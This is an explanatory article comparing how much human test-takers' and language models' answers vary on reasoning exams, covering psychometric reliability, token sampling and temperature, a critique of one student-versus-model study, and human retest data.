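# How human test-takers and language models differ in the variability of their answers on reasoning tests

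## What answer variability is and how it is measured

A standardised reasoning test gives everyone the same kind of questions under the same conditions and scores every answer by the same rule. The best-known ones are used in American university admissions, with undergraduate colleges using the SAT, graduate schools the GRE, business schools the GMAT and law schools the LSAT. Most of the questions call for reasoning from material on the page, such as a passage, a table, a short argument or an equation. For *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10,000 questions from five exams, including the SAT, GRE and GMAT. They describe the SAT as a baseline for the verbal and mathematical reasoning of school leavers and the GMAT as a heavier test of logic. In one type of GMAT question, the test-taker only has to decide whether the facts supplied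 are enough to work out the answer.

Researchers now give the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Answers vary for both people and models. Two students with the same schooling can get different scores, one student can get different scores on different days, and a model can pick option B in one conversation and option D in the next. Several different quantities are called "inconsistency", so a comparison between people and models means little unless the quantity is specified.

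A *respondent* is one person or one language model taking the test. The model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, stay fixed while it is in use. An *item* is one question. Most items are multiple choice, and a wrong option is a *distractor*, which test writers often design to match a known mistake. For example, a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up 4% lower, but a good test writer will offer "unchanged" as an option because people who simply cancel the percentages will choose it. Tang and colleagues sort distractors into four groups: those that contradict the text, those that rely on information from outside it, those that quote it correctly but misapply it, and those that result from a calculation error.

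### Four ways for answers to differ

*Between-respondent variability* is how much scores or answers differ between people or between models. For example, five friends might work out the tip on the same restaurant bill in their heads and get four different amounts.

*Retest variability* is how much a person's answers differ when they retake the same test or take an equivalent one. For example, a learner driver might pass a practice theory test on Monday and fail a near-identical one on Wednesday, without having studied or forgotten anything in between.

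The nearest counterpart for a model is *run-to-run variability*, which is how much one model's answers differ across runs with exactly the same prompt. A *run* is one attempt at an item or a test, with no memory of earlier attempts. For example, someone might paste a logic puzzle into two new chat windows and get two different solutions.

*Wording variability* is how much a respondent's answers differ across versions of an item that have the same meaning. For example, a shopper may calculate a price correctly when the sign says "a quarter off" but make a mistake when it says "25% off". For models, this is usually called *prompt sensitivity*, which covers layout as well as phrasing. The order of the options also affects models' answers, so Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, showed each item to their models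 four times, with each option appearing once in each position, and averaged the results.

Retest variability in people and run-to-run variability in language models are similar but not quite the same, because of what testing a person twice involves.

### True score and error

Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, has a simple model of retesting that goes back to the early twentieth century. It treats any observed score as the sum of two parts:

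observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, illustrate score variability with a thought experiment in which an eighth-grade student takes the same mathematics test a hundred times without any change in mathematical ability. In their invented data, the scores still vary around an average of 19.3, which is the student's *true score*. The standard deviation of the scores is 1.4. This is the *standard error of measurement*, the typical distance between a person's observed score and the average that person would get over many equivalent tests. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.) Traub and Rowley's list of causes for the variation includes mood, alertness, guessing, marking mistakes and luck in which questions came up.

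*Standard Error of Measurement* (Harvill, 1991) explains how to interpret the standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, a student whose true score is 50 on a test with a standard error of 2 will score between 48 and 52 about two-thirds of the time, and between 46 and 54 for 95% of the time.

The word "true" is unfortunate because a true score is only a long-run average. Someone who is good at ruling out implausible options will score too high every time, and in this model those extra points are part of the true score because they never average out. The error term includes only what changes from one sitting to the next.

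Nobody can run the thought experiment of testing one person many times because, as Traub and Rowley point out, people learn from a test, remember their answers, get tired and eventually refuse. Psychometricians instead test many people twice. Traub and Rowley give the scores of 199 eighth-graders on two 30-item mathematics tests designed to cover the same content at the same difficulty. Students who did well on one test mostly did well on the other, but one student's score rose from 5 to 16 and another's fell from 27 to 16.

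The agreement between two such sets of scores yields a correlation, the *reliability* r, and from it the standard error:

standard error of measurement = (standard deviation of the scores) × √(1 − r)

The variance of scores across a group is the variance of the true scores plus the average error variance. Traub and Rowley give the example of a group whose observed scores have a variance of 100. Real differences between students could account for 90 of that and error for 10, or the split could be 40 and 60. In the first case, reliability (r) is 0.9 and the standard error is about 3.2 points; in the second, r is 0.4 and the standard error is about 7.7 points. Both cases could produce the same list of scores in a single sitting, so one sitting is not enough to separate between-respondent variability from retest variability. The same problem affects comparisons of people with models.

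What counts as taking the test "again" can also vary. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as consistency across different occasions, different editions of the test or different raters, and these can give different figures. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, insist that no single definition is correct and that the investigator has to choose one based on what the scores are for. Giving people the same questions twice lets memory bias the result. Giving them new questions introduces chance, because one edition may happen to suit a student better than another.

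A model can be given the same item a thousand times without one run affecting the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so the pure effect of answering the same question afresh usually cannot be measured in them. In a model, this effect is the easiest to measure. Run-to-run variability is therefore narrower than retest variability, which normally also includes the effects of a new day and often of new questions.

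### How a model arrives at an answer

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In their example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Two runs starting from this text will draw the same next word about one time in three (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² = 0.33).

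*Decoding* is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, and then every run should come out the same, at least on paper. The more common choice is to draw at random, with a setting called *temperature* that makes the draws more or less concentrated on the likeliest token. According to *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025), almost all large language models use it. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, gives the formula:

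pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of drawing token i, τ is the temperature, and zᵢ is the token's *logit*, the raw score the network computes for it. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the network assigns logits of 2 and 1 to the only two possible tokens. Temperature changes the probabilities computed from these logits, but not the logits themselves. At temperature 1, the probabilities are proportional to e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, which gives 73% and 27%. At temperature 0.5, dividing the logits by 0.5 gives 4 and 2, so the probabilities are proportional to e⁴ = 54.6 and e² = 7.39, or 88% and 12%. As the temperature falls towards zero, the likelier token's probability approaches 100%. As the temperature rises without limit, both probabilities approach 50%.

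Many systems trim the list of tokens before drawing one. In top-p sampling, the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach some threshold and drops the rest (*Beyond Tokens*, 2026). With a threshold of 0.9, "that" would drop out of the example above, since "all", "the" and "your" add up to 0.92.

A model that answers with only a letter does not need to be run repeatedly to measure its variability. Säuberli and colleagues read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly from the logits, which an examiner cannot do with a student. This method does not work when the model first writes a *reasoning chain*, the intermediate text before its final answer, because the letter probabilities then depend on the chain, which differs from run to run. If a chain has 200 tokens and the most likely token has a 99% chance at every step, a run will follow the most likely path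 from beginning to end only about 13% of the time. Most departures are harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", but a lost minus sign stays in the text and affects every later step unless the model corrects it.

### Splitting the variance

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. An item's *success rate* for a model, p, is the share of runs in which the model gets the item right. The variance of the model's score on that item is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when p is one half.

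In principle, a person also has success rates, but nobody can observe them directly. Psychometricians estimate them with an *item response model*, which calculates the chance of a correct answer from the respondent's ability and the item's properties, such as its difficulty.

A test contains items with different success rates, and the *law of total variance* tells how they combine:

total variance = variance of the items' success rates + average variance within an item

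"Total" refers to picking an item at random and then running the model on it once. Wang uses this law to analyse tests of language models and calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance.

For example, if a model's success rates on three items are 1, 0.5 and 0, its average is 0.5. The variance between items is the mean squared distance from that average, (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.167. The variances within the items are 0, 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.083. The two parts add up to the total variance, 0.25.

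When answers are scored right or wrong, an average score of m always gives a total variance of m(1 − m), so any respondent who averages 50% has a total variance of 0.25. The average score does not determine how that variance divides between the items and the runs.

Two models that both average 50% on a 60-item test can differ in how much their scores vary. Model A always gets 20 items right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the remaining 20 right half the time. Model B has a 50% chance of getting each item right. If answers to different items are independent, the variance of the number of correct answers is the sum of p(1 − p) over the items, where p is the chance of getting an item right. Harvill uses the same sum for the error variance of people with a given true score. For model A, the variance is 20 × 0.25 = 5, so the standard deviation is 2.2 items, or 3.7 percentage points. For model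 B, the variance is 60 × 0.25 = 15, so the standard deviation is 3.9 items, or 6.5 points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 20 items at 1, 20 at 0.5, 20 at 0 | 60 items at 0.5 |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Variance of the success rates | 0.167 | 0 |
| Average variance within an item | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation over runs, same 60 items | 3.7 points | 6.5 points |
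| Standard deviation over runs, 60 new items each time | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |

*Shape* means how variability is spread over respondents, items and wrong options, as opposed to how much of it there is. A and B would tie in a league table, but there are 20 items that A will never get right however often it tries, while B will eventually get any given item right.

The last row of the table matters for comparisons with people. If every run uses 60 new items from the same pool, model A loses its advantage, because some sets will happen to contain more of the items it can answer. Some methods for estimating the error in human scores, including the binomial error model that Lee and Harris describe, assume that items are redrawn in this way. So comparing a published standard error for a real exam with a model's spread over reruns of one fixed test can make the model look steadier than the person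 simply because the person got new questions.

Temperature also affects how the variance splits within and between items. Suppose a model answers two items, each with two options whose logits are 2 and 1, as before. The correct option has the higher logit on one item, and the distractor has it on the other. At temperature 1, the success rates are 73% and 27%, and the average variance within an item is 0.197. At temperature 0.5, the rates are 88% and 12%, and the variance falls to 0.105. Near temperature zero, it approaches zero because the model almost always gets the first item right and the second wrong. Lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent but not more accurate, since its average success rate stays at 50%. Wang found a similar shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the noise came from differences between items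 at temperature 0.2 and from random draws at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent draws. That is reasonable for a model that answers each item in a separate run, but much less so for a person with a headache, who will do a little worse on everything that morning. Even a weak correlation between errors can make scores much more variable. If the errors on model B's 60 items had a correlation of only 0.05 with one another, the standard deviation of its score would rise from 6.5 points to nearly 13. If bad days matter, people's scores should vary more from sitting to sitting than item-by-item chance can explain.

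The shape of the answer distribution also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model gets a four-option item right half the time. If all its wrong answers fall on one distractor, two runs agree 50% of the time, but if they are spread evenly over the three distractors, agreement drops to 33%. Repeatedly choosing the same wrong option suggests a specific misconception, while an even spread looks more like guessing. The same applies to a class in which half the students get the item right, but there it also matters whether half of them are certain of the answer or every student has a 50% chance of getting it right.

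This arithmetic doesn't show what causes the variability. Tang and colleagues put forward a common explanation in a study that gave the same exam questions to students and models. According to this explanation, people's answers vary mainly because of background knowledge, test-taking habits, fatigue and individual strategy, while a model's answers vary because of random decoding, sensitivity to wording and fragile intermediate reasoning. The human causes mostly separate one person from another, whereas the model causes separate one attempt by a model from the next, so any test of the explanation needs to keep the four kinds of variability apart.

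## One study that tested students and models on the same exams

Tang and colleagues posted the first version of their study in May 2025 and added newer models in a later revision. Their question collection, ESTBook, has 10,576 items in 29 task types, from SAT algebra to GRE text completion. The SAT, GRE and GMAT supply 5,765 of the items, and the rest come from TOEFL and IELTS, which test non-native speakers' English. ESTBook has no LSAT questions.

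Five students and six models answered the questions. The models were GPT-4V and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 from Google, Llama-4-Scout from Meta and Qwen-VL-Max from Alibaba. Tang and colleagues prompted each model in three ways. In *example-based prompting* (also called in-context learning), the prompt includes five solved questions of the same type. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the model is told to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. In *tree-of-thought* prompting, it is told to develop several lines of reasoning and choose the best one. The researchers ran each model five times, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0.

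The common explanation of human and model variability comes from an appendix to this study. Tang and colleagues write that each student's mistakes are individual and cluster around whatever that student has practiced little, such as a particular grammar rule. A model, by contrast, can switch between right and wrong answers when someone rephrases the instructions or reorders the options.

According to the study, students also change strategy partway through a session and check their own work, for example by rereading the question or asking whether the units make sense. Models more often focus on an eye-catching but irrelevant detail and fail to correct themselves. Students do worse under time pressure and mental load, whereas models have more trouble matching a text with a table, an image or a recording.

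### How much the scores varied

Tang and colleagues report a standard deviation for the students and every model on every task. On SAT algebra, it is 14.2 percentage points for the students and 2.5 for GPT-5 with chain-of-thought prompting. Over all 29 tasks, the standard deviation averages 5.7 points for the students. For GPT-5, it averages 1.0 with example-based prompting, 1.5 with chain-of-thought and 2.1 with tree-of-thought.

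There are exceptions, in which a model varies more than the students. On an SAT reading task about a passage's information and ideas, the students' standard deviation is only 2.8 points, while Llama-4-Scout's is 4.8 with tree-of-thought prompting. Llama-4-Scout also varies slightly more than the students on GRE text completion (4.9 against 4.7). On the TOEFL task of picking out facts from a recording, the students' standard deviation is just 0.6, and the models exceed it in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and prompting method.

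The models' spread also grows with the amount of reasoning. For every model on every task, it is larger with chain-of-thought than with example-based prompting, and larger still with tree-of-thought. This would be expected if longer reasoning chains gave random draws more chances to change the answer. Changes in accuracy probably don't explain the increase. A score should become steadier as accuracy moves away from 50%, but in the first version of the study, GPT-4V's standard deviation on the SAT reading task rises from 0.3 to 1.1 as its accuracy rises from 73.3% with examples to 85.6% with tree-of-thought.

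However, the pattern is suspiciously regular. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third. Even if the true spread doubled at each step, about one comparison in ten should be in the wrong order by chance. With 29 tasks, six models and two steps, about 35 of the 348 comparisons should be reversed, but none are. This calculation assumes that the runs were independent, which they may not have been, but the figures are still best treated as rough.

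### Five people are not five runs

The students' standard deviation measures how much five people differ from one another, while a model's measures how much its own score changes over five runs. The students' scores could differ widely even if each student would get the same score on every attempt.

The human figure measures between-respondent variability, and the model figure roughly measures run-to-run variability. The study doesn't report retest variability, so it can't show whether a student's answers are less stable than a model's.

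It is fairer to compare the spread among the five students with the spread among the six models. With chain-of-thought prompting, the standard deviation of the six models' accuracies on SAT algebra is about 3.8 points, still far below the students' 14.2. On GRE data interpretation, which asks questions about charts and tables, the models vary more than the students, with a standard deviation of about 10.2 points compared with 6.2.

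The first version of the study, in which four of the six models were older, gives nearly the same result. The chain-of-thought accuracies on SAT algebra were 44.0, 55.6, 54.3, 48.6, 52.7 and 53.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. On GRE data interpretation they were 56.0, 37.3, 26.7, 42.7, 41.3 and 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. The standard deviation between those models was larger than that between the students on 12 of the 18 SAT, GRE and GMAT tasks. The table shows eight of the 18 tasks, with all figures in percentage points.

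| Task | Between five students | Between six models (first version, chain-of-thought) | Five runs of GPT-5 (chain-of-thought) | Five runs of Llama-4-Scout (tree-of-thought) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT information and ideas | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| SAT algebra | 14.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| SAT geometry and trigonometry | 5.4 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| GRE reading comprehension | 5.6 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
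| GRE numeric entry | 8.2 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| GRE data interpretation | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| GMAT critical reasoning | 4.9 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| GMAT data sufficiency | 6.1 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

Tang and colleagues write that human testers "generally show higher variability". This is true when humans are compared with repeated runs of a single model, but not with a group of different models.

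Neither group is a good sample, though. Five students are too few to estimate how much students in general differ. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the students' standard deviation of 14.2 runs from about 8.5 to 41. For data interpretation, the interval runs from 3.7 to 18, which easily includes the models' 10.2. The six models are not a random sample, because Tang and colleagues chose leading systems from a few companies.

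With so few people, one student can also produce most of the spread. If five students score 60, 90, 92, 93 and 95% on algebra, the standard deviation is 14.6 points, but without the first student it falls to 2.1. The standard deviation can be the same for a class in which one person never learned algebra and a class whose members are spread evenly from weak to strong.

### What changed between a model's runs

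The reported spread is hard to interpret even as a measure of one model's inconsistency. If the temperature changed from run to run, the spread combines random variation at a given temperature with the effect of the temperature itself. A model that always scored 80% at a temperature of 0.2 and always scored 70% at 1.0 would show a large spread, even though its score never varied at either setting. The appendix also lists a single temperature, 0.7, for all the experiments, which contradicts the range of 0.2 to 1.0.

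The number of items puts a limit on how much random draws can contribute. If a model's answers are independent and its success rates stay the same from run to run, its score on n items varies most when every success rate is one half, as with model B earlier. The limit is therefore:

maximum standard deviation = 50 / √n percentage points

SAT algebra has 243 items, so the limit for independent draws is 3.2 points, and they could account for all of GPT-5's standard deviation of 2.5. The SAT craft and structure task has 636 items, which lowers the limit to 2.0 points, but Llama-4-Scout's standard deviation there is 3.6 with example-based prompting and 5.1 with tree-of-thought. A standard deviation from five runs could exceed the limit somewhat by chance, but hardly by this much.

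Something must therefore have moved many of Llama-4-Scout's answers in the same direction within a run. A change of temperature is the obvious explanation. Each run may instead have covered only part of the collection, since random draws alone could produce a standard deviation of 5 points with about 100 items per run. In either case, "random decoding" is too simple a description of the figure.

The same limit applies to the students. If each of them answered all 243 algebra items, chance on individual items would contribute at most 3.2 of the 14.2 points. Most of the rest would have to come from something that affected many of a student's answers at once, such as weak algebra or a bad night's sleep. On the SAT reading task, with 180 items, the limit is 3.7 points, so chance alone could in principle explain the students' 2.8, and those five students may have been almost equally good at the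 task.

### The significance tests compare accuracy

To support their account of variability, Tang and colleagues cite a set of significance tests comparing the students with the best model on each task. They used McNemar's test, which takes two respondents who answered the same items and looks only at the items that exactly one of them got right. If b is the number that only the student got right and c is the number that only the model got right, the usual statistic is:

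χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A large value of the statistic means that either the student or the model was more accurate. Suppose they both answer 200 items, and each gets 30 right that the other gets wrong. The statistic is zero because their scores are equal, even though they disagree on 60 items. If the student alone gets 50 right and the model alone gets 20, the statistic is 900 / 70 = 12.9, a highly significant difference in the student's favor. The statistic doesn't measure whether either of them would give the same answers again.

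The test also needs a single right or wrong result per item for the students and another for the model. To use it on five students and five runs, a researcher has to choose one result from each group or combine several, for example by majority vote, which discards the variation that the explanation is about. If the tests are valid, they give good evidence that students and models differed in accuracy on most tasks, since 24 of the 29 are significant at the 5% level.

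At least one of the study's comparisons between students and models looks wrong. Tang and colleagues list humans as superior on GRE data interpretation, with a p-value below 0.001. In their accuracy results, however, the students average 55.5%, and GPT-4V reaches 73.3% with tree-of-thought prompting. GPT-4V isn't in the list of best models, so they may have left it out of the comparison. The study has other discrepancies. For example, fine-tuning raises Llama-4-Scout's accuracy on GRE numeric entry to 38.1% in the text but to 45.6% in the accompanying table.

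### The models' low mathematics scores

The accuracy figures are for models from 2025 and earlier, and some are low even for that time. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-5 scores 53.2% on SAT algebra, 33.9% on GRE numeric entry and 31.1% on GMAT problem solving. On GMAT integrated reasoning, which combines text with tables and charts, it scores 16.0%.

Other results from the period are much higher. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reproduces the scores that OpenAI published for GPT-4, a predecessor of GPT-5. GPT-4 got 700 out of 800 on SAT Math and 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE, about the 89th and 80th percentiles. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o3, also released before GPT-5, got at least 94% in every domain of Brazil's national university entrance exam, including mathematics. These exams have different questions from ESTBook, which includes many charts and tables, but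 it is hard to believe that GPT-5 could solve only a third of GMAT word problems.

Some of the low scores may come from how the study collected answers. In the first version, Gemini-Pro got 9.0% on GMAT data sufficiency with example-based prompting. Those questions have five options, so random guessing would give about 20%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model either repeatedly chose the same kinds of trap answers or often gave no answer that the scoring could recognise.

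A possible cause is that the listed settings include the line break as a "stop sequence", a piece of text that ends the model's output as soon as it appears. Chain-of-thought prompts ask for numbered steps, which models usually put on separate lines. If the setting worked as listed, a model that started a new line after its first step would have stopped there, without reaching an answer. This can't fully explain the results, because many chain-of-thought scores are well above chance.

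Tang and colleagues also tried a more specific prompt, which required the models to plan which parts of a table they needed before calculating. With this prompt, GPT-5's score on GMAT integrated reasoning rose from 16.0% to 71.9%, so the model evidently had much of the ability already.

An item that a model always fails adds nothing to its run-to-run spread. Suppose a model is cut off on the same 40 items out of 100 in every run, and has a 70% chance of getting each of the others right. Its standard deviation over runs is √(60 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 3.5 points. Without the cut-offs, if those 40 items also had a 70% success rate, the standard deviation would be 4.6 points, so the faulty test would make the model look steadier.

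### Whether the study measured the causes

None of the experiments isolates a cause of the students' variation. To separate knowledge from the other causes, the researchers would have needed a measure of knowledge other than the exam score. To test the effect of fatigue, they would have had to compare the same student fresh and tired, or the same items early and late in a session. To test the effect of strategy, they could have assigned strategies at random. Tang and colleagues cite studies in which students thought aloud while solving problems, but use them to argue that ESTBook's solution steps resemble the way good test-takers work, which doesn't explain why these five students got different scores.

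The evidence on the models is a little better, though it also falls short. No experiment in the study reorders the options or rephrases an item while keeping everything else the same. The comparison of three prompting methods comes closest. In the first version, GPT-4V's accuracy on SAT algebra was 28.4% with examples, 44.0% with chain-of-thought and 60.9% with tree-of-thought, a range of more than 32 points for a model whose standard deviation over runs is at most 2.9. But these prompts ask the model to do different things, much as telling a student to show all the working changes the student's method, so the range doesn't show how sensitive the model is to rewording alone.

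Tang and colleagues also describe individual cases. For a GRE sentence about the pace of technological innovation, the model chose the right pair of words ("tempo" and "constant") with chain-of-thought prompting but a wrong pair ("velocity" and "erratic") with tree-of-thought prompting. They conclude that the extra branches confused the model. They may be right, but with random decoding the same prompt could also have produced both answers on different runs. Only repeated runs of that item with each prompt would show whether the difference was due to the prompt or to chance.

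To study fragile reasoning, the researchers gave the models the correct results of earlier steps and scored each step separately. This method can locate errors but can't show which ones change from run to run. The researchers also suggest that small slips accumulate on questions that combine text, tables and arithmetic, producing errors that look systematic but aren't. An easy way to check this would be to run a model many times on a question of this kind that it gets wrong. If they are right, the model should give several different wrong answers. If it keeps choosing the same distractor, the error is systematic.

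The researchers assert these causes but did not measure them, so their explanation is a set of hypotheses. Most are plausible, and some have support from other research. But the standard deviations would look the same if, say, the students differed only in knowledge and fatigue had no effect.

### A design that would measure them

To separate the causes, a study would need to test many more students, each more than once. The relative error of an estimated standard deviation is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)), where n is the number of students, which gives 35% for five students and 10% for 51. Each student would take several equivalent editions of the test on different days, so that researchers could separate lasting differences between students from differences between one student's sittings.

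The researchers would then vary the suspected causes one at a time. To measure fatigue, they could randomly assign the order of the sections, so that the same items came early for some students and late for others. They would measure background knowledge beforehand with a separate test of vocabulary and mathematical facts. To measure the effect of strategy, they could teach half the students to predict an answer before looking at the options and let the other half work as they usually do. Students and models would both get randomly chosen wordings and option orders, and each student would see only one version of an item.

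For the models, the researchers would fix the prompt and temperature and run every item perhaps 50 times, then repeat this at other temperatures. To test for fragile reasoning, they could stop a reasoning chain at different points and have the model continue it many times from each one. If most continuations reach the right answer from one point but not from the next, the reasoning went wrong between those two points.

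An item response model could combine these results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty + sitting + wording

Here p is the chance that a respondent gets an item right in a particular sitting and wording. "Sitting" is how much better or worse than usual the respondent does that day, and "wording" is how much that version of the item helps or hurts the respondent. For a model with fixed weights and settings, the sitting term should be zero because each run starts afresh, and p already includes the randomness in how the model generates its answers.

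The explanation makes three testable predictions. The variance of the wording term should be larger for models than for people. Students should do worse on items late in a session, while models that answer each item in a separate run should not. The variance of ability should also be considerably smaller among students with similar scores on the knowledge test than among all students.

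## Giving the same test again: retests of people and reruns of models

Organisations that run admissions tests publish figures on how consistent their scores are, so that universities know how far to trust them. These figures draw on far more people than the five students in Tang and colleagues' study. ETS, which runs the GRE, gives the figures below in *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement*. It scores the verbal and quantitative sections from 130 to 170 and the writing section from 0 to 6.

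| GRE section | Reliability | Standard error of measurement | Gap between two scores that ETS treats as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 0.88 | 3.17 points | more than 9.0 points |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.94 | 2.56 points | more than 7.2 points |
| Analytical writing | 0.77 | 0.40 points | more than 1.1 points |

The last column allows for error in both scores. An applicant who scores 152 in verbal reasoning and 160 on the next attempt may not have improved.

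Low scores contain more error than high ones. In verbal reasoning, the standard error is 4.3 points at a score of 130, 2.5 at 160 and 1.7 at 170. Part of the drop at the top is probably because nobody can score above 170.

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, gives an average reliability above 0.90 for each of the eight 2021–22 administrations in *The Law School Admission Test*. Law schools also receive a score band around each result. Its width comes from the standard error of measurement, according to LSAC's *LSAT Score Bands*. In earlier years that standard error was about 2.6 points, on a scale from 120 to 180.

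### What a different day adds

ETS calculates its verbal and quantitative figures with an item response model, without testing anyone twice. The figures reflect luck with the questions and slips on individual items. But the calculation treats a bad day as lower ability, so only retests can show how much scores vary from day to day.

Newsom's (2025) lecture slides on psychological measurement give GRE retest reliabilities from Lee and Wai (2023) of 0.82 for verbal and 0.91 for quantitative reasoning. Error therefore makes up 18% of the variance in verbal scores and 9% in quantitative scores when people take the test on separate occasions, half as much again as the 12% and 6% in ETS's figures. The standard errors would rise from 3.17 to about 3.9 points for verbal and from 2.56 to about 3.1 for quantitative.

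This comparison is rough. ETS's figures are for a shortened GRE, and most of those tests took place after Lee and Wai published their paper. Some people also study hard between two attempts while others don't, and their uneven improvement counts as error in a retest correlation.

Older LSAT records suggest that the day matters less. Of 1,868 people who had scored 152 and took the test again, 65% did better, 9% got the same score and 26% did worse. If the changes follow a normal curve, these shares imply an average gain of 1.9 points and a standard deviation of about 3.7. An error of 2.6 points on each of the two tests would alone produce a standard deviation of 2.6 × √2 = 3.7, so bad days would add almost nothing to the spread. But this result covers only one score level on one exam, so it isn't conclusive.

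GRE scores also rise on a second attempt. Newsom's slides give average gains of 1.49 points in verbal and 1.43 points in quantitative reasoning, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations. These gains are much smaller than the error in any one person's score, so many people who retake the exam will score lower the second time.

Practice and study are obvious reasons for the gain, but part of it may come from who chooses to retake the test. People who were unlucky the first time have more reason to try again, and on average they won't be unlucky again, so the average score would rise even if nobody had learned anything. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving everyone both tests, regardless of their first score.

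### The same 64 syllogisms a week later

In an experiment published in 2022, Dames, Klauer and Ragni gave 100 people the same 64 syllogisms twice, a week apart, in random order and without telling them which answers were right. A syllogism has two premises, such as "all architects are bakers" and "all chemists are bakers". For each syllogism, participants chose one of eight possible conclusions or "no valid conclusion".

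In this example, nothing follows about architects and chemists, because both groups may be bakers without sharing any members. But across six earlier studies, 47% of participants concluded that all architects are chemists, and only 31% gave the correct answer.

Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026), in *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, reanalysed the data to find out whether people have stable patterns of answers. Counting changed answers would treat every change as equally large, so they built a measure of distance. It describes each answer by four yes-or-no features:

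- whether the conclusion is universal ("all" or "no", rather than "some")
- whether it is positive
- whether it runs from the first term to the last
- whether it runs from the last term to the first

"No valid conclusion" has a "no" for all four features. The distance between two answers is the number of features on which they differ. "All architects are chemists" is at a distance of 1 from "some architects are chemists" and 3 from "no valid conclusion". To compare two complete tests, the researchers squared the distance for each of the 64 syllogisms, added the squares and took the square root.

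They then compared every person's first test with every person's retest. The average distance was 11.48 when the two tests came from different people, and 2.44 less (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 2.69) when they came from the same person.

A distance of 11.48 would result if 33 of the 64 answers differed by two features each and the other 31 were identical. The distance within one person, 9.04, would take about 20 such differing answers. People's retests therefore resembled their own first tests more than other people's, but still differed substantially from them. Some of that difference comes from learning, because performance often improved in the second week even without feedback.

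According to the analysis, whether two tests came from the same person explains only about 1% of the variation in distance. This share is small because only 100 of the 10,000 pairs came from the same person. For those pairs, the distance is reduced by 2.44, roughly one standard deviation of the distances.

The researchers also asked which answers were likely to change. They measured how far each answer departed from the same person's answers to closely related syllogisms. If a person concludes "all" on one syllogism but "no valid conclusion" on most of the related ones, the "all" answer is unsystematic.

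Unsystematic answers were less stable, while systematic errors tended to persist. If a syllogism had a valid conclusion and the person had found it, an answer one standard deviation less systematic had 0.72 times the odds of being right again, which would lower a chance of 80% to 74%. If nothing followed from the premises and the person had missed this, an answer one standard deviation less systematic had 1.41 times the odds of being corrected on the retest, which would raise a chance of 30% to 38%.

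This result depends on which syllogisms count as related. When Bombach and colleagues treated all 64 as equally different from one another, the main effect disappeared.

They also sorted the participants into three groups by their typical answers and by how systematic those answers were. The most systematic group got 67.2% right, the least systematic got 37.9%, and the group in between got 30.3%. The two lower-scoring groups differed mainly in the direction of the conclusions they preferred.

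A test-taker can answer consistently without reasoning well, though. "No valid conclusion" is correct for 37 of the 64 syllogisms, so someone who always chose it would be perfectly consistent and score 58%.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that individual strategies contribute to the variation in people's answers. People seem to follow their own rules, and their answers change most where those rules don't determine the answer. But Bombach and colleagues inferred the rules from the answers, and the same pattern could arise if people guessed on the syllogisms that confused them.

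### Why a model's answer changes

A model's weights don't change between runs, so a changed answer must come from the way the system produces text.

The familiar cause is the random draw of tokens. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, but in practice the answers often still differ.

Rounding is one possible reason. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. It calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

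A model's logits depend on a huge number of such sums. Providers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the chips divide up the additions. Different hardware can also add in a different order. A token might have a logit of 14.2031 when the servers are busy and 14.2029 when they are quiet. If the closest competing token has 14.2030 both times, the choice of token changes, and everything after it may change too. A long reasoning chain has many more places where a near-tie can occur than a single-letter answer does.

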